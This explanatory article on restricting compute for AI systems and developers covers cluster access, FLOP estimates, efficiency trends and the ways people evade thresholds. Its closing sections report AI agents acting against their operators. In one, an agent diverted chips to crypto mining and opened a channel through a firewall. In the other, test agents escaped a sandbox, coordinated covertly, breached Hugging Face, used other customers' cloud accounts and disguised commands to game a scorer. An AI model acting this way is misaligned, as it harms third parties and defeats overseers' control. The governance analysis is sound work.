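# Restricting access to the computers behind powerful AI: limits on the system and on its developers

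## What access to a powerful AI system's computers consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A long calculation sets the weights, and a much shorter one uses them to answer each request. Both need computing power, or compute, which covers the chips and the operations they perform in a given time. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and people reach those chips through doors, accounts, queues and file permissions. The owner controls who can use each of these, which is why proposals for governing AI often treat compute as a point of control.

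### The shared mainframe

Access to scarce central computers was already being rationed in the early 1960s, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did much of its scientific computing on a mainframe, a large central machine that many users share. Van Vleck (2025), who worked on the machine as a student and later as a programmer, reports in *The IBM 7094 and CTSS* that MIT's IBM 7094 cost about $3.5 million and managed roughly 350,000 additions a second. Under an agreement with IBM, MIT used it for one eight-hour shift, other New England colleges used it for the second, and IBM kept the third. A user's program had the whole machine to itself until it finished or exceeded its time estimate, at which point a small monitoring routine ended it. Some jobs also took priority. IBM's president raced yachts, and operators had orders to interrupt whatever was running when the job that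 calculated yacht handicaps came in.

From 1963 MIT also offered time-sharing, in which the machine switched so quickly between people at separate terminals that each seemed to have a computer of their own. This required more detailed rules, and *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011) gathers recollections from the people who wrote them. An administrator, Richard Mills, assigned account names and passwords, and every midnight a program updated the record of how much of their allotted time each user had used. Each group had a set number of login slots. When the machine was overloaded, software picked someone who had logged in beyond their group's slots, gave them three minutes' warning and logged them out. Modified hardware protected the supervisor, the program that ran the machine, from users by blocking certain instructions in their programs.

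One doctoral student, Allan Scherr, evaded these controls. He had about four hours of machine time a semester and needed many more to simulate the system's performance. His research had already required him to put measuring code inside the operating system, the same program that tracked each user's time, so he was able to add an instruction that reset his recorded usage to zero whenever he neared the limit. When the staff removed his code and took away his privileges, he had the password file printed and used it to log back in.

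### The parts of an AI cluster

The present-day counterpart of the mainframe is the cluster, a group of computers that a fast network joins into one resource. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of language models, describes one. Meta trained the largest model on up to 16,000 of the cluster's 24,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Each server holds eight chips, each rack two servers, and each pod 192 racks. Eight pods sit in one building, and the links between chips run at 400 gigabits a second. The cluster had 240 petabytes of storage. Much of the strain on storage came from checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state that a job saves at intervals so that it can restart after a fault.

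Clusters can now extend beyond one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network that joins more than 100,000 chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), across several neighbouring data centre buildings. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of 504 chips in 63 servers, with physically separate networks for calculation, storage and management. The servers have to keep in step, so one slow server stalls the whole job. Ordinary users don't need physical access to the hardware. On the cluster that *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes, they connect through front-end machines, while monitoring runs over a separate path in read-only mode.

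Users reach the chips through a scheduler, the program that decides which job runs where and when. Slurm is a common one. *Resource Limits*, from SchedMD, the firm that maintains Slurm, lists the limits an administrator can set: how many jobs a user may run at once, how many chips a job may use, how long it may last, and how many chip-minutes a whole group may use. When a group uses up its total, Slurm normally kills the group's running jobs and starts no new ones. Slurm does not enforce the per-user limits in its accounting database until an administrator turns enforcement on. If a limit covers one named model of chip, a user can avoid it by requesting "a GPU" without naming the model, unless the administrator has added a script that rejects such requests.

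Quotas mostly serve routine purposes. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a private facility of about 4,700 chips whose scheduler reserves capacity for large training runs and uses the rest for lower-priority work.

### Training, inference and agents

Training is the calculation that produces or changes the weights. The model takes in text as tokens, which are short fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the computation required, which is about six operations per weight per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that make the prediction, and the other four calculate how each weight should change.

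Inference is running the finished model, so it needs only the first two. A single answer therefore costs little compared with a training run, but a company with many customers pays for inference continuously.

Training and inference used to be easy to tell apart, but they now overlap because much recent training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, which is inference, then a program scores the attempts and training favours whatever scored well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning campaign that used about 10,500 chips for around four weeks. For every chip that was updating the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 were running it. A rule that limited only "training chips", and not "inference chips", would not have covered most of the chips in that campaign.

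An agent is an AI system that acts through tools over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats. The commands usually run on different machines from the ones that hold the weights. For Beam, these machines were spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions. An agent has whatever access its account has, so if the account can submit jobs and load the weights, the agent can run more copies of the model.

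### Five kinds of access

"Having access" to such a system can mean at least five things, and a person may hold one without the others.

| Kind of access | What the holder can do | What the holder cannot do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the building | Cut the power, unplug cables, damage or carry off hardware | Log in, start a job, or read an encrypted disk |
| Administering the cluster | Create accounts, set quotas, stop any job, open most stored files | Read files whose encryption keys are kept elsewhere |
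| Submitting jobs | Run programs of their own choosing, up to a quota | Raise the quota, stop strangers' jobs, or open files closed to their account |
| Reading or changing the weights | With reading: copy the model. With changing: alter the model that everyone else uses | Run the model without chips to run it on |
| Querying the model | Send requests and receive answers | Copy or alter the weights, or remove the safeguards around the model |

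Someone who can physically enter a data centre can stop its computers but learns little about the work they are doing. Even a firm that operates the data centre and rents it out knows little about that work. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), the firm can see the number and type of chips in use, when they run, and how much internet traffic passes through.

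Administrators have the most access, since they can usually grant themselves the right to submit jobs and often the right to open the weights. Slurm lets a cluster restrict a set of machines to named groups of users, but according to GSI's *Slurm*, a page of notes from a German physics laboratory, the root account, which has full control of the machine, can always access them. Intermediate roles include Slurm's "coordinator", who can add users to an account, change their limits and cancel their jobs. The copy of the manual at linuxmanpag.es advises that this be a trusted person.

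Unlike other kinds of access, reading the weights can't be undone once someone has copied them. An administrator can close an account or cancel a job, but quotas and passwords don't restrict a copy on someone else's chips. Changing the weights is dangerous for a different reason, because the altered model stays in place and everyone who queries it gets the altered version.

If a company lets a developer submit jobs but not load the weights of its best model, she can still prepare data, measure the network, test a new training program on a small stand-in model, and train her own model from scratch. Training from scratch doesn't require special privileges. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small language model, of about 0.6 billion weights, on three supercomputers without administrator rights on any of them. But she cannot run the protected model on her own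 chips, retrain it, or take a copy of it. To reproduce a fault that appears only when the real weights load, she needs help from a colleague with more access.

A rule that bars an employee from opening a model's weights is easier to write than to enforce. Every checkpoint from the training run contains the weights, so the file permissions have to cover all of those copies as well as the final file. If a colleague later runs her code under an account that can open the weights, her code can open them too, so somebody would have to review it first. File permissions also don't stop her from training another model instead of using the company's, which she can do if her computing quota is large enough. The quota she would need can be calculated.

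### Counting the compute

The standard measure is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a training run:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{operations per second} \times \text{share of peak speed achieved} \times \text{seconds}$$

The second term is the peak speed of one chip. The third is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Take 1,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, at 40% use, for a day of 86,400 seconds:

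$$1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

With 100,000 such chips, the daily total is a hundred times larger, and the run takes about 29 days to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP, which has been used as a legal reporting threshold.

Published figures support the 40%. Meta achieved 38% to 43% with Llama 3. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which checks a model of computing performance against published runs, also cites 46.2% on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises engineers to aim above 40% and to look for a fault if they get less than 30%.

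The assumed speed matches an older chip, the H100. Meta got 400 trillion operations a second from each H100 at 41% of peak, which puts the peak just under $10^{15}$. NVIDIA lists a peak of $4 \times 10^{15}$ for its current Rubin chip in the same 16-bit number format, so 100,000 of them at 40% use would reach $10^{26}$ operations in about a week. Chips run faster on numbers with fewer digits, and NVIDIA's figure for an 8-bit format is $17.5 \times 10^{15}$. On paper that cuts the week to 40 hours, though a real run might not sustain 40% use at that speed. These are a manufacturer's peak figures, but a quota set as a number of chips clearly allows more computation with each generation of hardware.

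Chip counts and dates alone give an outsider only a wide range for the total computation used in training. Beam's first stage of training used 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The GB300 came after the H100 and before Rubin, so if the run used 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, the total is between $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, at the H100's speed, and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, at Rubin's. A lower-precision format could make the total higher.

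A second way to count the operations in a training run is to multiply the model's number of weights by the number of tokens it trains on, and then by six. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which *MLSYSIM* calculates as $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The developer with 1,000 chips of the older kind could match that in 17 days, but she would need almost eight years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. A quota of that many chips therefore lets her build a model that was respectable a few years ago, but leaves her far from training a rival to the best current ones.

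### Whose access

A company or government can limit access for the AI system, its developers and outside users. Limits on the system apply to the amount of compute it runs on and the accounts its agents use. Developers, who design, train and maintain the system, often have privileged access, which means any access beyond an ordinary user's. Examples include administering the cluster, changing the weights and using the model without its safeguards. Outside users range from a customer typing a question to a firm renting ten thousand chips to train its own model.

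Access is hardest to restrict for developers, because the people best able to build, repair and check a powerful system need the same access that would let them misuse it. Tighter limits reduce the opportunity for misuse but also leave fewer people able to find and fix problems.

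## Why restricting compute is proposed, and what weakens the case

The case for restricting compute needs three premises to be at least roughly true: dangerous AI capabilities depend on large amounts of compute, whoever controls the compute can deny it to a particular user, and the harm prevented by denying it outweighs the benefits lost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was the founding statement of this case. Sastry, Heim and seventeen co-authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and several universities, were confident that compute matters and that governments and companies can control it, but much less sure when controlling it would do more good than harm.

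### The case as first stated

Companies have kept buying more compute and getting better models from it. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing 350 million-fold in all. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so much of the growth must have come from spending more on larger clusters. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", which are power laws in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers a language model's error at predicting text by roughly the same proportion. Sastry and colleagues caution that these laws predict this error well but are less reliable for performance on a specific task.

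Compute is also easier to control than the other things a company needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons:

- **Detectability.** A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a building that satellites can photograph.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other people from it, and two users cannot have the same computing time.
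- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Supply chain concentration.** One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

Data and algorithms are hard to control once someone publishes them. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

A government could use its control of compute to see who is training large models (visibility), to steer chips towards projects it favours (allocation), or to stop people who break the rules (enforcement). Cloud providers might report very large jobs, for example, or withdraw access from a customer who skipped a required safety audit. More ambitious enforcement ideas included chips that cannot join large clusters, chips that a regulator can disable remotely, and training runs that start only after several parties have given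 cryptographic approval. Sastry and colleagues called such mechanisms highly speculative and disagreed among themselves about which would be desirable.

Some proponents of restricting compute wanted regulators to act before training because acting afterwards is harder. Running a single copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, which a regulator would struggle to find. Someone can also steal the model's weights.

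### The compute a capability requires keeps falling

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $t$ years a ceiling of $C$ operations allows what would have taken

$$C \times r^{t}$$

operations at the start. The last column below shows how long the developer with 1,000 H100-class chips would need, starting two years from now, to match a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations, or almost eight years of her computing time, today.

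| Yearly fall in the compute required | What a fixed ceiling is worth after two years | Time the 1,000 chips would then need |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times as much | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 36 times as much | 80 days |
| 10-fold | 100 times as much | 29 days |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times as much | Under a day |

Nobody knows which row is right. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

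Several estimates are near the bottom of that range. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 calculation of 2.83 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives 3.5 from the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. This method includes improvements made after the initial training, but the paper had only two families of models from which to work out how capability responds to compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about three, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and of competition between sellers, but it measures the cost of running models, not the compute needed to train them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares that figure with two others, and all three imply a halving every six to eight months. One of the three is a guess by Dario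 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Other methods give much higher numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at models that reached the same capability with successively less training compute. It finds yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls the method "quite unreliable" because it has so little data. The sixtyfold figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. That analysis fits a trend at each capability level to the models that set a new low for training compute, then averages the trends using weights chosen by judgement. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates a reduction of several times a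 year, possibly ten or more. It also warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Whoever sets a ceiling should probably plan for a yearly reduction between threefold and tenfold, without much confidence in either end.

However, an average rate may overstate what people with little compute gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer. The other was a better division of compute between model size and training data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gain in efficiency would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. If so, a limit that keeps a user at a small scale would leave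 them further behind than the table suggests. This is a good reply, but it rests partly on extrapolation and covers only the initial stage of training. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the recent gain comes from better data, which could well help small training runs too.

Sastry and colleagues anticipated the efficiency objection and answered it by separating absolute from relative capability. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper, but building this year's best model gets more expensive, so the leading models remain with a few companies that a regulator can watch. This helps if the danger comes from the newest models, but much less if it comes from a fixed skill, such as designing a pathogen, because that skill eventually becomes cheap enough for anyone to obtain.

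The other answer is to lower the compute limit over time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global halt to training above a set amount of compute. They concede that any fixed figure would soon be out of date, so they would have a panel of experts revise it using broad capability tests, and lower it whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. They don't want the tests to replace the compute limit, because a test can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

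There is no agreed starting point for such revisions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that name an absolute ceiling on training range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. That thousandfold gap equals more than six years of progress at threefold a year, or three years at tenfold. According to *The Closing Window*, revision would stop working once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

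### Training can be spread across many sites

A user who cannot get a large cluster might assemble many small ones. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues still described massively decentralised training as technically infeasible. Rahman (2026) used a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* to estimate what such training would cost.

In an ordinary cluster, the chips exchange corrections to the weights at every training step, so they need fast links. A family of algorithms called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for some number of steps, around 20 in many of Rahman's configurations. The sites then compress their changes, send them over the internet, average them, and start again from the result.

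Rahman, who works at MIRI, imagined a well-funded organisation hiding from a regulator that monitors power use, internet traffic and satellite images. No site may have more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which is the registration limit in the strictest proposal Rahman found. The sites communicate over ordinary 100-megabit connections, and the organisation has about two years. The simulation then estimates how much useful training it gets:

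$$C_{\text{quality}} = C_{\text{throughput}} \times \eta \times \chi$$

Here $C_{\text{throughput}}$ is the number of operations the chips perform. The factor $\eta$ is the share that remains useful after the losses from training at separate sites, the largest of which usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have diverged. The factor $\chi$ accounts for memory. A small site can hold only a small model, so the organisation trains a model that is too small on too much data. $C_{\text{quality}}$ is the compute that a well-planned run in a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

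| Training compute, after the loss from working apart | Sites | Cost of hardware | Single-cluster run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that an organisation could cross every existing or proposed threshold without owning a site large enough to require registration. This is correct about the thresholds, but the costs rise steeply. Going from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ multiplies the hardware bill by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only about three. Developers can therefore evade low ceilings easily, but would still find it very hard to disperse the largest training runs.

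The estimates at the cheaper end of the table are also better supported. The largest published run with these methods, Covenant-72B, used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about half the compute in the first row. The $10^{26}$ row is more than 200 times larger than that run, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency penalties to experiments with no more than 16 copies of the model. Some assumptions also favour the evader, who is assumed never to run out of good training data or have to wait for a slow site. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the precise values above $10^{26}$ FLOP substantially uncertain.

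Dispersal becomes a bigger problem as compute requirements fall. If requirements fall tenfold a year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations now will take $10^{24}$ in two years, and an organisation could then train a model with that capability at two hidden sites with $1.6 million of chips. If requirements fall threefold a year, the same reduction would take a little over four years.

Rahman also rates the effectiveness of six countermeasures, based on judgement rather than the simulation. A registry of chips that can verify their own location rates best, with high effectiveness against private groups and medium against states. But existing chips lack this feature, and it cannot be added to many of them. Rewards for whistleblowers rate high against private groups, because any of the people needed to install and maintain hundreds of sites might talk, but low against states. Inspections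 at short notice rate medium against both.

Rules that count only processing speed leave a gap, since 50 older A100 chips calculate about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times as much memory, so they can hold a much larger model. Requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of memory would raise the cost of an illicit training run of $10^{25}$ operations by roughly half. Rahman rejects monitoring internet traffic because it is encrypted and easy to disguise. Bandwidth caps would hinder private groups, but only by slowing everyone else's connections too.

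All of this concerns organisations that can buy their own chips. A developer whose employer removes her from its cluster would need a backer with at least a million dollars or so to do the same.

### Models improve after training

A threshold on training compute also doesn't account for the abilities a model gains after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, describes three ways this happens.

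The simplest method is to use more compute for inference, by having the model reason for longer or make many attempts. With one such technique, a model with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

People can also build a better system around the model. Google's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. These additions cost little compared with training, and anyone can copy a published design. The remaining possibility is to combine a model with something its makers never had, such as classified data or special equipment. Goemans and colleagues admit that the size of this effect is very hard to estimate because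 the people who hold those assets keep them secret.

Finished models can be retrained with little compute, which adds to the difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a new purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Sastry and colleagues had already cited a case in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with one chip and $200. They also noted that some specialised models took little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than $10^{23}$ operations.

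Inference also needs compute, so a limit on total use would still apply to a user who replaces training with inference. How much the limit helps depends on the task. A quota would slow down a search for security flaws in thousands of programs, which takes a great deal of inference, but a single harmful design might take only a handful of answers. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could watch for unusual surges in inference, but they doubt that misuse would reliably stand out from legitimate work, and they see large legal and commercial obstacles to inspecting what customers do.

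They also answer a second objection, that extra inference and clever tools achieve little without a strong underlying model. Most of the impressive examples did use models at or near the frontier, so restricting those models still matters. But they respond that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level by adding inference and tools of their own, even if the best results still require the best models.

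*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what regulators could use once training is over. The training thresholds it reviews do not account for inference. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring $10^{26}$ operations of training when a model answers in one pass may require only $10^{24}$ if the model can sample many answers or reason at length.

Ansari then rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, including metering each request, limiting a customer's rate of use, filtering outputs and suspending a deployment. A high rating means only that a major provider runs the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. Most of these mechanisms work when the company serving the model cooperates and the user has modest skills. Ansari finds none of them adequate against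 a state that runs the model itself. The ratings also involve considerable judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, but cannot govern what happens to those models afterwards. Limits on the compute an AI system itself may use would fill part of that gap.

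### What restriction costs

Even a limit that works might do more harm than good, and Sastry and colleagues describe the main ways this could happen. Monitoring computing jobs can expose private information about people and companies. Reports to a regulator put commercial and strategic secrets in one place, where spies will look for them. Permits and checks slow down an industry that has grown quickly partly because most people can use computers without permission.

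Central control of compute also gives power to whoever holds it. Established companies might use the rules against competitors, and a government might use them to suppress dissent. If regulators can disable chips remotely, a hacker or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes could use the same mechanism.

As a remedy, the authors propose keeping restrictions narrow. They would exempt small-scale computing, use methods that protect privacy, review thresholds at least once a year, and provide legal safeguards such as judicial review. They would reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Narrow restrictions seemed realistic in 2024. The authors estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022 were AI chips for data centres, and that renting enough of them for $10^{26}$ operations would cost at least $100 million, so a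 rule at that level would have affected only large companies.

But a narrow limit stays effective only if the regulator lowers the threshold as the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, and a lower threshold catches more ordinary users. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate training from $10^{22}$ FLOP. Many university groups could reach that threshold, since 16 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed do so in about 18 days.

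*Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign and finds that current limits allow enough for them. To see whether tighter limits would help, it also estimates the needs of typical academic and business projects, which overlap heavily with those of the campaigns. With the compute for one biomedical research experiment, someone could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, counting each fake image, word in a cloned voice or token of generated text as one piece. A limit low enough to prevent that would also stop the experiment. For harms of this kind, the damage from denying compute very likely outweighs the benefit, and regulators need other tools. The case for limits is stronger for dangers that appear only in the largest models, where a limit affects few people and the possible harm is greatest.

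### What a limit can still do

If each objection is partly right, a compute limit delays people but does not stop them for good. The length of the delay follows from the efficiency formula. A user held to a fraction $1/k$ of the compute that the leading companies used for some capability can match it after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

years. For someone with a hundredth of the compute, this comes to about four years if requirements fall threefold a year, two and a half at sixfold, two at tenfold, and a little over one at sixtyfold. The delay would be longer if efficiency gains depend on scale, and shorter if the user can make up the difference with inference, tools or someone else's weights. Even a year or two could be valuable if defenders use it, for instance to repair the software flaws that the next generation of cheap models will be able to find.

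A limit also makes evasion harder to hide. An organisation that has to run dozens or hundreds of sites to evade it spends more, buys more chips and employs more people who might report it. Regulators can still use a threshold on training compute to decide which few models to examine first, and a cap on inference restricts how many copies of a model someone can run, even when it cannot prevent an individual harmful answer.

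The objections are weakest when a company restricts access to its own computers. The evader Rahman describes has its own chips, and the hardest cases in Ansari's analysis involve a state running its own models. A company can keep one of its developers off its cluster by closing her account, which requires no chip registry or treaty.

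## Limiting the compute an AI system can use

An AI agent uses a cluster much as a developer does, through an account that can submit jobs, open files and send network traffic. The cluster's owner can restrict that account like any other. Enforcing the restrictions is harder, because an agent that writes and runs programs can find ways around them, as Allan Scherr did at MIT in the 1960s.

### Four kinds of limit

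"Limiting an AI's compute" can mean any of four settings, and an administrator can change each one without touching the others.

| Limit | What it sets | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | How much compute the agent may use | No more than 1,000 chips at once | What the agent does with those chips |
| Permission | Which machines, files and weights it may use | It may query the model but not open the file of weights | How heavily it uses what it may use |
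| Isolation | Which networks and other programs it can reach | It can fetch approved software but not browse the internet | Anything it does inside the boundary |
| Time limit | How long one run may last | Six hours, or a million tokens | Whether a new run can pick up the work |

An agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, a closed-off computer that the company can wipe afterwards. A quota on chips limits how much text the model can produce. Permissions and isolation determine what a command can do when the sandbox runs it.

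If one agent can start others, each with a fresh time limit, the administrator needs a quota for the whole group as well as limits on each agent.

### What a quota changes

Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 H100-class chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second each. The model has 100 billion weights. At two operations per weight, it needs $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations for every token. Chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so assume 10% of peak speed, well below the 40% typical of training:

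$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.1}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}$$

If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough for 10,000 copies working at once.

Halving the quota leaves 5,000 copies, each with the same weights as before, writing at the same speed and able to solve the same problems. At 16 bits per weight, the model occupies 200 gigabytes and needs three H100s to hold it in memory. To stop it from running at all, the company would have to cut the quota below three chips, which can produce enough tokens for about 30 copies.

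The number of copies matters most when any one copy will probably fail at the task. Suppose each copy has one chance in 10,000 of finding a particular security flaw in an hour, independently of the others. With 10,000 copies, the chance that at least one finds it in that hour is 63%. With 5,000 copies it is 39%, and with 100 it is 1%. But 5,000 copies running for two hours also have a 63% chance, so a quota without a time limit mostly just delays the discovery. Real copies aren't independent. They tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these chances, but if they can share what they find, the chances rise.

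A time limit restricts what each copy can do. At 50 tokens a second, a copy that runs for an hour writes 180,000 tokens, and one that runs for a day writes 4.3 million. Some problems need the longer run, no matter how many copies are available.

### ROME and the diverted chips

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent that misused chips its developers had already assigned to it. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model for carrying out software tasks. The model's commands ran in sandboxes.

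Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers that were training an AI agent. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had issued the commands responsible. It had diverted chips from training to mining and, in one instance, opened a connection to an outside address that could let someone there get past the firewall. The task instructions did not call for either action, and neither was needed to complete the tasks.

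According to the paper, the team responded with more training. It sorted the incidents into types, built tasks that hid similar temptations, and trained the model on examples of those tasks being completed safely. The paper gives no figures for the chips diverted or the money lost. It explains the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, based on the team's own reading of its logs.

A smaller quota would only have reduced the amount of mining, since the agent was using its own job's chips. Permissions that kept its commands off the training chips would have prevented the mining. Stricter isolation would have made it pointless, because a miner earns nothing without contact with an outside network. The firewall detected the traffic, but the violations continued across several runs before anyone traced them to the agent.

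### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two detailed accounts, both from August, are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the second with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

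OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, so OpenAI let agents fetch the software they needed to install from an internal library. Many of the agents shared one login.

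In May, during training runs, agents had begun leaving notes for each other in that library, and some used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the library offline. Responders found that its administrator controls had been compromised. They rebuilt the library, removed the shared login and blocked the flaws they knew of. OpenAI restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

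The new round of tests involved tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the library as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login credentials that people had left exposed online. This let them run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and download four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

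The agents also used other people's computers, which OpenAI's quotas did not cover. One agent took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not breached. From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored files and stolen credentials in a customer's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name.

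OpenAI and METR give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online. METR says they had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. OpenAI had not built that check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score and used the extra computing to try to get one.

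Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its research systems, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as a record of several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

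The independent investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it ran, though always on a small scale.

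### Which limits would have mattered

A quota would have been a poor defence. OpenAI doesn't publish the size or speed of its models, but using the figures from the worked example, 1,200 agents would need about 120 chips, and the 700 attackers about 70. If the real model takes ten times as many operations per token, the 1,200 agents would need about 1,200 chips, still few for a company that trains frontier models. Since the tests involved tens of thousands of agents, a quota low enough to prevent a group of 1,200 would also have stopped the tests.

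The number of agents mattered once they could communicate. Together they reached results that no single agent could have reached, partly because some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Halving a quota therefore leaves each copy's ability unchanged only if the copies are isolated from each other.

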